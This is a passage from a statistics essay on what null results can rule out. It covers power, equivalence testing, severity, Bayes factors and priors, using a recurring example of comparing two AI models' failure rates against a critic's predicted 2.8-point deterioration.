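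Neyman's "only then" was too strict for the same reason. A test with low power can also refute a prediction if the estimate is far enough from it. With 450 prompts per model, the evaluator has only 29% power to detect a 2.8-point difference. Suppose the new model fails 2 points less often than the old one in the sample. With a standard error of 2 points, this result is non-significant, but it is 2.4 standard errors below the critic's prediction. If the critic were right, an estimate this low or lower would occur less than 1% of the time.

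All of this assumes that the test's actual power equals its intended power. Hoenig and Heisey criticize Cohen's argument for making this assumption, which can be badly wrong. If the evaluator's prompts came in clusters, and this tripled the naive standard error as it did in the reading-comprehension test, the correct standard error would be 3 points instead of 1. A correctly calculated test would then have only about 15% power to detect a 2.8-point difference. It would give a non-significant result 85% of the time if the critic were right, and 95% of the time if the models were equally good.

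## Ruling out an effect with the observed estimate

An evaluator who has the estimate can leave power aside and test the critic's claim directly. The null hypothesis is now that the new model fails at least 2.8 points more often than the old one, and the evaluator tries to reject that instead of trying to reject zero. With D for the observed difference, the test rejects the critic's claim at the 5% level when

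$$\frac{D - 2.8}{SE} < -1.645, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad D + 1.645 \times SE < 2.8$$

Only a low estimate counts against a claim of "at least 2.8", so the whole 5% lies in one tail of the normal curve and the cutoff is 1.645 rather than 1.96. The claim also covers larger differences, such as 4 or 10 points, but the evaluator need not test those separately because an estimate too low to fit 2.8 fits them even worse.

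The left side of the second inequality is the upper bound, the largest difference that the data do not reject at this level. If this bound is below the predicted minimum, the evaluator has excluded the prediction. With a standard error of 1 point, the estimate must be below 2.8 − 1.645, or about 1.16, to exclude it.

| Observed difference (points) | Significantly different from zero? | Upper bound | Excludes 2.8? | Severity of "below 2.8" |
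|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 1.64 | yes | 0.997 |
| 1.0 | no | 2.64 | yes | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | no | 3.14 | no | 0.90 |
| 1.9 | no | 3.54 | no | 0.82 |

The last column gives the severity, which is the probability of an estimate larger than the one observed if the true difference were exactly 2.8. All four results are non-significant and come from a test with 80% power at 2.8, so the argument from power leads to the same conclusion for each. However, only the estimates of 0 and 1.0 rule out the critic's prediction.

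An estimate of 1.0 rules out the predicted effect of 2.8 in a one-sided test at the 5% level, with a p-value of P(Z < −1.8) = 0.036. It does not do so at the 2.5% level, which is why the 95% confidence interval, which leaves out 2.5% at each end, reaches 2.96 and still includes the prediction. An evaluator who wants the stricter standard should adopt it before seeing the data, and would then need an estimate below 0.84.

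If the models are equally good, the estimate falls below 1.16 in about 88% of studies. If the new model is exactly 2.8 points worse, 5% of studies give an estimate that low and wrongly exclude the true difference. Estimates between 1.16 and 1.96 reject neither zero nor 2.8, and they occur in about 10% of studies if the models are equally good and 15% if the new model is exactly 2.8 points worse. Such a result is inconclusive and does not confirm the critic's prediction.

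The rule uses the standard error calculated from the data rather than the one assumed when planning. If clustered prompts raise the standard error to 3 points, an estimate of 1.0 has an upper bound of 5.9, which shows that the study excludes very little. The rule therefore works even if the planning assumption was wrong, but an evaluator who ignores the clustering in the analysis will still report a standard error of 1 and an upper bound of 2.64.

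### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Medical researchers use the same calculation in non-inferiority tests, which reject a deterioration larger than a set margin. Daniël Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that these tests suit a new treatment that may be slightly worse than the existing one but must not be noticeably worse. The margin in these tests is the largest loss the decision-maker will tolerate, whereas in the running example it comes from the critic.

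Sometimes a difference in either direction would be a problem. A generic drug, for example, should not deliver much less or much more of the active substance into the blood than the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) sets out the standard test for this case. The researcher chooses a lower and an upper margin and runs two one-sided tests, one against differences at or below the lower margin and one against differences at or above the upper margin. The two drugs count as equivalent only if both tests reject.

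Running both one-sided tests at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test cuts off 5% at its own end. Running two tests does not double the error rate, because the result must pass both. If the true difference lies beyond the upper margin, a false claim of equivalence requires a false rejection in the test against that margin, which happens at most 5% of the time.

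For an observed difference of 1.0, the 90% interval runs from −0.64 to 2.64, so the evaluator could claim equivalence within 2.8 points either way. Equivalence is harder to establish than the absence of a deterioration that large. If the models are equally good, the study would establish equivalence 75% of the time, while the one-sided test would rule out the deterioration 88% of the time. The evaluator doesn't need the lower margin, because the critic predicted only a deterioration and would also be wrong if the new model were 4 points better.

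Lakens describes an invented experiment that passes one of the two tests and fails the other. Researchers make 15 people carry heavy boxes to tire them, and want to check that this does not change their mood by more than half a point on a rating scale. The tired group's mood is 0.32 points lower than that of 15 controls, with a 90% interval from −0.99 to 0.35. The interval excludes an improvement of half a point but not a drop of that size. It also includes zero, so Lakens calls the result inconclusive.

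Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, argued against the power approach, which many drug researchers then used with an estimated power of at least 80% at the margin. He considered a study of about 12 subjects (10 degrees of freedom) with margins of 20 units either side of zero. If the observed difference is 10, the products count as equivalent under the power approach when the standard error is 6, but not when it is 2, because the difference is then significant. The two one-sided tests give the opposite results. With a standard error of 6, the 90% interval reaches 20.9, just past the margin, so equivalence is not shown. With a standard error of 2, the products count as equivalent because the interval runs from 6.4 to 13.6, well within the margins.

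Schuirmann also calculated how often the power approach would pass products that differed by exactly the margin. The maximum rate depends on the size of the study. It was 6% with 10 degrees of freedom, 10% with 40 and 12% with 100, and it approaches 20% as studies grow. Some users of the approach had thought the rate was 5%, the level of the significance test, and others had thought it was 20%, the complement of the power. The error rate of the two one-sided tests never exceeds the level the researcher sets.

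The weakness of the two one-sided tests is that an imprecise study has little chance of passing. When the standard error is a quarter of the distance between the margins, two identical products pass less than 25% of the time. Hauck and Anderson had proposed a more powerful test, whose p-value is the difference between the two one-sided p-values. Schuirmann objected that a study with one-sided p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which is far from rejecting either margin, would then show equivalence with a p-value of 0.04. This is a strong objection, because the test gains its extra power by declaring equivalence even when the data are compatible with large differences in both directions.

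Schuirmann's procedure has become more common in psychology, medicine and drug regulation, according to a University of Oxford announcement of research by Jakub Tomek and colleagues, but many life and natural scientists still rarely use it.

### When non-significance is enough

Neyman's condition of 95% power also follows from the upper bound. Non-significance alone rules out the predicted minimum only if the upper bound falls below that minimum even for the largest non-significant estimate, which is just under 1.96 standard errors. The upper bound for that estimate is just under 1.96 + 1.645 = 3.605 standard errors, and the test has 95% power when the true effect is 3.605 standard errors from zero. Neyman's standard therefore required 2,980 prompts per model, about 66% more than 80% power requires.

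The two cutoffs move in opposite directions as the sample grows:

| Prompts per model | Standard error | Significantly worse if the estimate is above | Excludes 2.8 if the estimate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 2.0 | 3.92 | −0.49 |
| 1,800 | 1.0 | 1.96 | 1.16 |
| 2,980 | 0.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 7,200 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| 28,800 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2.39 |

With fewer than 2,980 prompts, some estimates are low enough to be non-significant but too high to exclude the prediction. With more than 2,980, some estimates are significant but still low enough to exclude it. At 2,980 the two cutoffs are equal, so a result is non-significant exactly when it demonstrates equivalence within 2.8 points.

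Siebert and Ellenberger (2019), in *Validation of automatic passenger counting*, prove in general that an ordinary significance test with the right sample size is an equivalence test with the two error rates swapped. The chance of missing a difference as large as the margin becomes the chance of falsely claiming equivalence, and the chance of finding a difference when there is none becomes the chance of failing to show equivalence when there is no difference.

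They needed this result because a German industry standard had used the wrong test. Transport companies share ticket revenue and subsidies partly according to sensors that count passengers at vehicle doors. Suppose two companies have revenues of a billion euros each, and the counts determine 10% of that money. If one company's sensors count 1% too many passengers and the other's 1% too few, two million euros a year are misallocated. The standard therefore allowed a systematic error of at most 1%, and a system passed if a test found no significant difference between its counts and a manual count.

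The standard limited the manufacturer's risk, the chance that an unbiased system would fail, to between 5% and 10%. It set no limit on the chance of approving a system with a 1% error, and the sample size formula implied that this chance was 50%. The test could also fail very good systems. Siebert and Ellenberger describe a sample of three measurements with errors of one, two and two passengers, out of 1,000 or more who boarded. The average error is tiny, but the errors vary so little that the average differs significantly from zero.

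The sample size depended on a guess about how much the errors would vary. If the sensors were noisier than that, a biased system was more likely to pass. In an equivalence test, by contrast, extra noise widens the confidence interval and makes approval harder. The industry association adopted the equivalence test in its 2018 revision.

### Significant results that exclude the prediction

In the study with 7,200 prompts per model, there was a significant difference of 1.0 point, and the upper bound of its confidence interval was 1.82 points. The interval therefore excludes the critic's figure of 2.8 points.

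Mayo (2018), in *Tour I Power*, discusses a case from the statistician Stephen Senn in which a trial compares an asthma treatment with a placebo in two groups of 200 patients. The trial measures how much air patients can breathe out in one second, and the researchers regard an improvement of 200 ml as clinically relevant. The observed improvement is 90 ml with a standard error of 45 ml, which is statistically significant. But if the true improvement were 200 ml, an estimate this low would occur less than 1% of the time. The one-sided upper bound is about 164 ml, so the treatment seems to help, but by less than the clinically relevant amount.

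The box-carrying experiment leads to the same conclusion if each group has 200 people and the mood difference is still 0.32. The 90% interval narrows to between −0.50 and −0.14, barely inside the margin of half a point. Mood dropped, but by less than the researchers had said would matter.

Researchers can also test whether an effect is large enough to matter by checking whether the lower end of the interval lies above the margin. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) combine this with the equivalence test in what they call three-sided testing, which checks whether an effect is significantly below, within or above the chosen margins. They report that adding this test doesn't raise error rates or reduce power. For the critic, this means a study could establish the prediction as well as refute it. In the evaluator's original study, an estimate of 5 points would have a one-sided lower bound of 3.36, which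 would show that the deterioration exceeds 2.8.

### Planning a sample for exclusion

Designers usually choose a sample that is likely to detect an effect of a given size. An evaluator who expects the critic to be wrong should choose one that is likely to exclude it. The necessary sample depends on the true difference, here called θ, as well as on the prediction:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + z)^2 \times 2 \times 0.09}{(0.028 - \theta)^2}$$

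with z = 0.84 for an 80% chance of exclusion and 1.28 for a 90% chance. The formula keeps the 10% failure rate of the earlier calculations for both models.

| True difference (points) | Chance of excluding 2.8 with 1,800 prompts per model | Prompts per model for an 80% chance | Prompts per model for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 1,420 | 1,970 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 2,100 | 2,910 |
| 1.0 | 56% | 3,430 | 4,760 |
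| 2.0 | 20% | 17,390 | 24,090 |

If the models are equally good, ruling out the predicted effect takes fewer prompts than detecting it, because the test for ruling it out is one-sided. But the required sample grows rapidly as the true effect approaches the prediction, because the distance between them is in the denominator. If the new model is really 2 points worse, the critic is wrong, but the evaluator would need nearly ten times the original sample for an 80% chance of showing it.

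Planning on a true difference of zero is therefore optimistic, and Lakens warns against it when researchers have reason to expect a small effect. For margins of half a standard deviation either way and a 90% chance of success, he calculates that a study needs 88 people per group if the true effect is zero and 109 if it is a tenth of a standard deviation. If the true effect is zero, testing only the upper margin requires 70 per group.

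### Severity

Exclusion at the 5% level is a yes-or-no verdict, and it separates estimates of 1.15 and 1.17 that are almost the same evidence. Mayo and Spanos's severity is a graded alternative. Their idea is that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the test would probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. For the claim that the true difference is below some value d, a worse fit is a larger estimate, so

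$$\text{severity}(\text{difference} < d) = P(\text{estimate} > \text{observed estimate}, \text{ if the difference is } d)$$

For an observed difference of 1.0 and the critic's 2.8, the severity is P(Z > 1.0 − 2.8) = P(Z > −1.8) = 0.96. An observed difference exactly at the significance cutoff of 1.96 gives P(Z > 1.96 − 2.8) = 0.80, which is the test's power at 2.8. Power is therefore the lowest severity that any non-significant result can give the claim.

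| Claim about the true difference | Severity if the estimate is 0 | Severity if the estimate is 1.0 | Severity if the estimate is 1.9 | Power at that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| below 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| below 2.8 | 0.997 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| below 3.6 | over 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Severity can be high even when power is low. The small study, with 450 prompts per model, had only 29% power to detect an effect of 2.8 points. Its estimate was −2 points, so the claim that the effect is below 2.8 points has a severity of 0.99.

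As a calculation, severity adds nothing to confidence bounds. The severity of "below 2.8" is one minus the one-sided p-value for the critic's claim, and the 95% upper bound is the value at which severity reaches 0.95. Mayo accepts that a researcher could get the same numbers by changing the null hypothesis, as Senn recommends, but she thinks severity gives the reason for doing so.

Her dispute with Hoenig and Heisey is about that reason. From their example with an estimate of 1.4 and an upper bound of 3.04, they concluded that once we have a confidence interval, "power calculations yield no additional insights". Mayo (2018), in *Tour II How Not to Corrupt Power*, replies that they had run a one-sided test for an increase. The interval that matches such a test has only a lower limit, here −0.25, so the test gave them no reason to look for an upper bound. She is right about the matching interval,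 but this matters little when someone has predicted a minimum effect. The prediction is reason enough to test it, and the interval that matches that test has an upper limit.

Mayo has a better argument against sorting values into those inside an interval and those outside. If the evaluator observes 1.5, the 90% interval runs from −0.14 to 3.14 and contains both zero and 2.8. The result can fairly be called inconclusive, but the claim that the effect is below 2.8 has a severity of 0.90, which is considerable support. Mayo cites the ecologist Mark Burgman, who found that a confidence interval made data on threatened species look inconclusive when a severity assessment showed evidence of decline. A defender of intervals can correctly answer that a set of intervals at many confidence levels carries the same information as a severity curve, but few researchers publish such a set.

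People who prefer likelihoods have a deeper objection. Steven Goodman, whose case against p-values Mayo discusses at length, objects that a p-value concerns only one hypothesis and depends partly on results that nobody observed. Both objections also apply to severity, which is a tail area too. An estimate of 1.155 just excludes the critic's prediction, with a severity of 0.95, but that estimate is only twice as probable if the models are equally good as if the difference is exactly 2.8. Mayo answers that tail areas describe what the test could detect, and that she isn't comparing two single values. This justifies using severity to measure how well a study has tested a claim, but it doesn't justify reading 0.95 as the probability that the critic is wrong.

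### Margins fixed in advance and bounds read off the data

The critic predicted a difference of 2.8 points before the study, so the evaluator had a specific value to test. Even if no one had predicted a difference or set a tolerable loss, the evaluator could still have reported that the data exclude differences above 2.64. Lakens wants researchers to specify the margin in advance, whereas Mayo accepts working out afterwards which effects the data rule out and considers which effects matter to be a question outside statistics.

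Reading a bound off the data does not by itself raise the error rate. The upper bound lies at or above the true difference in 95% of studies, whatever margin it is later compared with. An evaluator who gets a bound of 2.64 and only then thinks of testing 3 points will still make false exclusions at most 5% of the time.

An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the result misleads readers by presenting it as a standard that the new model might have failed to meet. Every study has an upper bound, so someone can always name a margin just above it. With an estimate of 1.9 and a bound of 3.54, the evaluator could announce that the study rules out "a meaningful deterioration", meaning 4 points. The study does rule out 4 points, but the word "meaningful" hides the fact that it doesn't rule out the critic's 2.8. The defence expert in the gabapentin case similarly worked backwards to a relative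 risk of 3.18. Lakens advises authors to state the margin wherever they state the conclusion, even in an abstract, because "no meaningful effect" with margins of 0.9 standard deviations is a much weaker finding than the same claim with margins of 0.2.

Changing the error rate after seeing the data is worse. For the estimate of 1.5, the 95% upper bound of 3.14 does not exclude the prediction, but the 90% upper bound of 1.5 + 1.28 = 2.78 just does. An evaluator who would have reported the 95% bound if it had excluded the prediction, and switches to the 90% bound because it did not, is running a 10% test and should say so.

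## How much a null result should change one's belief

None of the error rates so far gives the probability that the critic is right. To get one, a reader must begin with a probability for the prediction before the study, which statisticians call a prior. Bayes' rule then revises it:

$$\text{odds after the study} = \text{odds before the study} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

If a reader considers only two possibilities, that the models are equally good or that the new one is exactly 2.8 points worse, and learns only that the result was non-significant, the likelihood ratio in favor of no difference is the 4.75 given earlier for 80% power. This ratio doubles each time the type II error rate halves.

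| Power at 2.8 points | Likelihood ratio for zero against 2.8 | Probability of the prediction, starting from 50% | Probability of the prediction, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.75 | 17% | 65% |
| 90% | 9.5 | 10% | 49% |
| 95% | 19 | 5% | 32% |

A reader who was 90% sure of the critic's prediction should still think it more likely than not after a null result from a test with 80% power. A significant result from the same test would be stronger evidence, because it is 16 times as probable under an effect of 2.8 as under an effect of zero (80% against 5%). The two outcomes are equally informative only at 95% power, where each gives a ratio of 19. This also helps explain why Neyman demanded 95% power.

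### Areas and heights

For a reader who also knows the estimate, the likelihood ratio favoring zero over 2.8 is about 50 to 1 if the estimate is 0 but only about 3 to 1 if it is 1.0. Starting from even odds, the probability of the prediction falls to 2% with an estimate of 0 and 25% with an estimate of 1.0. Starting from 90%, it falls to 15% and 75%. Both estimates exclude 2.8 at the 5% level, and for the estimate of 1.0 the one-sided p-value for the critic's claim is 0.036. A reader who started at 90% could therefore reject the prediction at that level and still give it a probability of 75%, which seems odd.

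The p-value is an area under a curve, whereas the likelihood ratio compares the heights of two curves at one point. An estimate of 1.0 or lower occurs 3.6% of the time if the true difference is 2.8 and 84% of the time if it is zero. Someone told only that the estimate was "1.0 or lower" should therefore favour zero by 23 to 1. That ratio is so large mainly because "1.0 or lower" includes estimates below 1.0, which favour zero more strongly than 1.0 does. At exactly 1.0, the curve centred on zero is only three times as high as the one centred on 2.8.

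Significant results have the same problem. The Psychonomic Society's *We want more power* compares two experiments with significant results. In the low-power experiment, the observed p-value is 9.3 times more likely under a real effect than under no effect, while in the high-power one it is only 1.83 times more likely.

The ratio also depends on which value is compared with 2.8. When the estimate is 1.0, a true difference of 1.0 fits the data best, and the data favour even that value over 2.8 by only 5 to 1. If a study with 7,200 prompts per model found a difference of 1.9 points, the p-value for the critic's claim would again be 0.036, but the data would favour 2.8 over zero by 270 to 1. The true difference would probably be near 1.9, so the critic would be wrong, and someone who said "no difference" would be much further off. A reader who considered only zero and 2.8 would be almost certain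 of 2.8, even though the data exclude it.

### What the prediction says about size

The critic said "at least 2.8", which is not the same as "exactly 2.8". To compare zero with a range of differences, we need to say how plausible each one is if the prediction is true, and then average the probability of the data over them. The resulting ratio is a Bayes factor. If the alternative is a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives a closed formula for it:

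$$\text{Bayes factor for zero} = \sqrt{1+k}\; \exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2} \cdot \frac{k}{1+k}\right), \qquad k = \frac{\tau^2}{SE^2}$$

with z for the estimate divided by its standard error. For an estimate of 0, a standard error of 1 and τ = 2.8, this is √8.84, or about 3. Other readings of the prediction give very different answers from the same data:

| What the alternative says about the true difference | Estimate 0 | Estimate 1.0 | Estimate 1.9 |
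|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2.8 points | 50 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| Anywhere from 2.8 to 5.6, all equally plausible | 437 | 19 | 1.0 |
| Above zero, smaller more plausible (half a normal curve, standard deviation 2.8) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| Either direction, smaller more plausible (normal curve, standard deviation 2.8) | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.60 |

Each entry is the number of times more probable the data are under zero, so figures below 1 favour the alternative.

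The normal curve gives only 3 because it puts 28% of its weight on differences within a point of zero, which would produce an estimate of 0 almost as often as no difference would, and only 16% on the differences of 2.8 or more that the critic predicted. "Exactly 2.8" is the reading of "at least 2.8" most favorable to the critic. Larger differences fit a low estimate even worse, so an estimate of 0 counts against the prediction by at least 50 to 1.

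### The case for Bayes factors

Dienes and Mclatchie (2017), in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing*, want a method that can distinguish between evidence for the null hypothesis, evidence for the theory, and too little evidence to choose. A large p-value cannot do this. They model the theory with the half-normal curve in the third row of the table. If earlier work suggests an effect of about E, they treat effects up to about 2E as plausible, and smaller ones as more plausible because published studies tend to overestimate effects. By a convention dating back to Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor above 3 in favor of either hypothesis is evidence worth noticing.

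In one experiment, people held a hot or a cold pack and then chose a treat for themselves or for a friend. In the original study of 53 people, 75% of those who held the cold pack chose the treat for themselves, compared with 46% of those who held the hot one. A replication with 861 people found a non-significant difference in the opposite direction, and the Bayes factor favours no effect by about 25 to 1. Another replication had only 24% power to detect the original 5-point advantage on a maths test. It found a 4-point difference in the opposite direction, and despite the low power, this result favours no effect by about 3 to 1.

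Dienes and Mclatchie's example of a high-powered null result that provides almost no evidence is less convincing. People who recalled behaving unethically had judged a room to be 13.3 watts darker than people who recalled behaving ethically. A replication with 121 people and planned power of over 90% found a difference of 5.5 watts (p = 0.87), giving a Bayes factor of 0.97, where 1 would mean no evidence either way. Dienes and Mclatchie explain that 5.5 is almost halfway between zero and the original effect. But their figures imply a standard error of about 32 watts, which gives only about 7% power to detect a difference of 13.3 watts. Even an observed difference of exactly zero would have been nearly as uninformative. The power calculation seems to have assumed the original effect in standard deviations, but judgements varied far more in the replication. An ordinary confidence interval would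 also have revealed the problem.

Bayes factors have a clearer advantage when no one has specified a minimum effect size. The exclusion rule requires a minimum, but a theory may provide only a typical size or a maximum. The critic in the running example did specify a minimum, so this advantage matters less there.

### The dispute over default alternatives

Most researchers who compute a Bayes factor use their software's default alternative, usually a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, instead of building one from a theory. For example, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a normal curve centred on zero and treats Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong. With τ = 2.8 and those thresholds, the evaluator could observe no difference at all and still have to call the result inconclusive. Even with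 an exact tie, reaching a Bayes factor of 10 would take about 22,700 prompts per model.

A wider prior curve makes it easy to support the null instead. For the same estimate of 0, a curve with a standard deviation of 10 points gives a Bayes factor of 10 in favour of the null, and a curve with a standard deviation of 28 points gives 28, because a wide curve puts most of its weight on very large differences that the data contradict. Simonsohn (2015) argues in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects* that the default test in effect compares zero with a "biggish" effect, and so classifies a small real effect as zero. In his simulations of studies with 50% power, the test wrongly supported the null about 5% of the time when the true effect was 0.64 standard deviations, and five times as often when it was 0.28. He also reanalysed a Facebook experiment in which seeing pictures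 of friends who had voted raised voting by 0.39%. The effect was significant (p = 0.02), but the default Bayes factor favoured no effect by 35 to 1.

The defenders' answer is that the alternative should state the actual prediction. Rouder, Morey and colleagues argue that there is "no free lunch": a valid test of the null needs a well-specified alternative. Dienes and Mclatchie accept that the answer then varies with the alternative and think that it should. Their example is a study in which washing one's hands softened moral judgements by 1.11 points on a seven-point scale. A replication with 126 people found 0.15. If the theory allows any difference from 0 to 6 points, the data favour no effect by 11 to 1. If it predicts effects on the scale of the original, the half-normal curve gives only 2.7 to 1. They prefer the second because the question was whether the original finding would replicate.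 (Against an effect of exactly 1.11, the ratio would be well over a thousand to one.)

This is a good answer in principle, but Simonsohn (2019), in *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers*, found that researchers seldom act on it. All ten papers used a default prior. One had 16 participants and reported that the data supported the null by 4.2 to 1. But its confidence interval ran from −0.32 to 0.67 standard deviations, and the data were slightly more probable under a small effect of 0.2 than under zero. Another paper reported a similar Bayes factor, about 5 to 1, from data precise enough to exclude all but small effects. A reader could not have told from the Bayes factors alone which study was informative. Some Bayesians share this concern. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* criticizes researchers who fail to turn what they know into a prior.

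Simonsohn's further objection applies even to a carefully chosen alternative. In his example from *If you think p-values are problematic, wait until you understand Bayes Factors* (2019), an economist called Milton predicts that a rise in the minimum wage will increase unemployment by between 1% and 10%. Unemployment rises by 1%, which is within Milton's range, but the Bayes factor supports no effect. This happens because an observed rise of 1% would be very improbable if the true effect were 5% or 10%, and Milton gave those values as much weight as 1%.

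Whether this is unfair depends on how precisely the study measured the rise. With a standard error of 0.6 points, an observed rise of 1% favours zero over Milton's range by 3 to 1, but a true effect of 1% remains entirely plausible. With a standard error of 0.3, the same observed rise favours Milton's range by 11 to 1. The Bayes factor averages over the whole range, so Milton's prediction gets less support for including large effects that didn't appear. That is reasonable if he thought 10% as likely as 1%. If he meant only that the effect would be at least 1%, the average doesn't test his claim. Simonsohn prefers to compare zero with a single value, the smallest effect of interest to the theory. For the critic that value is 2.8, so the comparison is again the plain likelihood ratio.

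Lovric shows that the choice of curve can reverse the direction of the evidence. Whenever an estimate is more than one standard error from zero, the Bayes factor favours an effect if the curve is narrow enough and favours zero if it is wide enough. If the evaluator observes 1.5 points, a curve with a standard deviation of 2 gives a Bayes factor of 0.91, and one with a standard deviation of 2.8 gives 1.10. This reversal is harmless because both figures amount to no evidence. But in a sample of 5,000 with p = 0.05, Lovric gets Bayes factors from 0.62 to 20.7, depending on the curve.

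Reporting the evidence across a range of effect sizes avoids having to defend the choice of just one. *On Bayes factor functions* (2025) plots the Bayes factor against the effect size expected under the alternative hypothesis, and Simonsohn's "Hyp-Chart" plots the likelihood ratio for every possible true effect against zero. For the evaluator's estimate of 1.0, a Hyp-Chart would show that the estimate is 1.6 times as likely if the true difference is 1 point as if it is zero, and equally likely if the difference is 2 points or zero. The estimate would be 3 times as likely under zero as under 2.8 points, and 55 times as likely under zero as under 4.

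### The probability that the prediction is true

All of these ratios compare a hypothesis with the hypothesis that the difference is exactly zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) distinguishes the claim that an effect is zero from the claim that it is negligible. A Bayesian can instead calculate the probability that the difference is at least 2.8 points. In a comment on Simonsohn's 2015 post, the statistician Andrew Gelman said that one can do Bayesian inference for a lifetime without computing a Bayes factor.

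The reader states a prior over all possible differences, updates it with the estimate, and adds up the probability at and above 2.8. With a normal prior of mean m and standard deviation τ, the updated curve is also normal:

$$\text{mean} = \frac{D/SE^2 + m/\tau^2}{1/SE^2 + 1/\tau^2}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{1/SE^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

The mean is a compromise between the observed difference D and the prior mean, and the more precise of the two counts for more. In the study with 1,800 prompts per model:

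| Prior for the true difference | Probability of at least 2.8 before the study | After an estimate of 0 | After an estimate of 1.0 | After an estimate of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: every difference equally plausible | undefined | 0.3% | 3.6% | 18% |
| A sceptic's: centred on 0, standard deviation 2.8 | 16% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 12% |
| The critic's: centred on 4, standard deviation 2 | 73% | 1.3% | 9% | 30% |

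The first row reproduces the one-sided p-values for the critic's claim. A reader with a flat prior can therefore interpret a severity of 0.96 as a 96% probability that the critic is wrong, but for other readers this interpretation would be correct only by coincidence. A flat prior is also a strange belief, because it makes a 50-point deterioration as plausible as a half-point one.

For an estimate of 1.0, the prediction has a probability of only 9% even under the critic's own prior. A reader who began with even odds on zero and 2.8 would give it 25%, because that reader had ruled out everything in between. A true difference of 1 or 1.5 points fits the estimate best and would also make the critic wrong, so allowing for such differences lowers the probability of the prediction.

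This method still needs a prior, and in a small study the prior can affect the answer more than the data do. With 450 prompts per model and an estimate of 0.2, the sceptic would give the prediction a 5% probability and the critic would give it 31%. With 7,200 prompts and an estimate of 1.0, both would give it less than 0.1%.

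## Where the predicted minimum comes from and what its exclusion refutes

Every test of the critic's claim so far has used the figure of 2.8 points. If the critic had said only that the two models fail at different rates, no null result could have contradicted the claim. Suppose the evaluator sent 1.8 million prompts to each model and observed no difference. The upper bound on the difference would be about 0.05 points, so a true difference of 0.01 points would still be possible, and it would make the claim true. A study can exclude a difference of at least 2.8 points, but what we learn from that depends on how the critic arrived at 2.8.

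### Theories, earlier estimates and decisions

Sometimes a theory fixes the number. In the nineteenth century most physicists thought that light was a wave in a medium called the ether, which filled space and through which the Earth moved. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley, in *On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther*, reported an attempt to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the halves back and forth along two perpendicular paths, and recombined them, which produced a pattern of light and dark bands called fringes. If the ether is at rest, light takes slightly longer on the path that lies along the Earth's motion. Turning the apparatus through 90 degrees swaps the two paths and should shift the fringes by

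$$\frac{2D}{\lambda} \times \frac{v^2}{c^2} \approx 2 \times 20{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\frac{30}{300{,}000}\right)^2 = 0.4$$

of a fringe width. Each path had a length D of about 11 metres, or roughly 20 million wavelengths (λ) of yellow light. The Earth's orbital speed v is 30 km per second and the speed of light c is 300,000. Anyone who wanted a smaller prediction had to change the theory, the speed of the Earth or the apparatus.

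Few predictions in psychology or medicine come from a calculation like this. Researchers replicating an earlier finding often use its estimate as the prediction, which is likely to be too large. Vu (2022), in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Selective Publication?*, imagines many studies of a drug whose true effect is 2.5, each with a standard error of 1. The estimates average 2.5, but the significant ones average 2.99 because low estimates do not reach significance. This happens even if journals publish everything, as long as replicators choose only significant results to replicate.

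The exaggeration grows as power falls. If the new model is really 1 point worse than the old one, 17% of studies with 1,800 prompts per model give a significant result, and the significant results that show a deterioration average 2.5 points. A critic who took a predicted minimum from one of these studies could predict too large a deterioration and still be right that the new model is worse.

The same problem affects the power of replications. In 2015 a large team published replications of 100 psychology studies. According to *Replication Studies*, a chapter of Lakens's textbook, the team had about 92% power for the effects observed in the original studies, but only 36% of the significant original results replicated. Vu fitted a model that assumes no manipulation of results and replications that match the originals, and it still predicted a replication rate of only 55%. Many of these replications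 must have had far less than 92% power for the true effect.

One remedy is to start from the lower end of the earlier confidence interval. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does this for trials that compare a new drug with an established one to show that the new drug beats a placebo. In its example, the confidence interval for the established drug's advantage over placebo in earlier trials runs from 10 to 16 units. The largest permissible margin is then 10 units, although the interval's midpoint is 13. Regulators usually expect a stricter margin in case the established drug works less well in the new trial. A margin of 4 units would preserve at least 60% of the advantage.

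The number can also come from a decision rather than a prediction. For trials meant to show that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than the old one, the European Medicines Agency wants a margin based on knowledge of the disease and patients' experience. It warns that a fraction of the old drug's effect cannot serve as this margin, because losing a large part of a very effective treatment's benefit may seriously harm patients.

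### Simonsohn's small telescopes

Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) sets the minimum for replications at the effect size that would have given the original study 33% power, so the minimum does not depend on the original estimate. Researchers who report an effect should have had a sample large enough to detect it, just as an astronomer who reports a new planet must have had a telescope strong enough to see it. If a replication excludes effects as large as the minimum, the original study had less than one chance in three of detecting whatever effect exists.

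Suppose the critic's evidence was an earlier study with 450 prompts per model, which found that the new model failed 5 points more often. The standard error was 2 points, so this was significant. A normal curve has 33% of its area more than 0.44 standard errors above its centre. The effect that gives 33% power therefore lies 0.44 standard errors below the significance cutoff:

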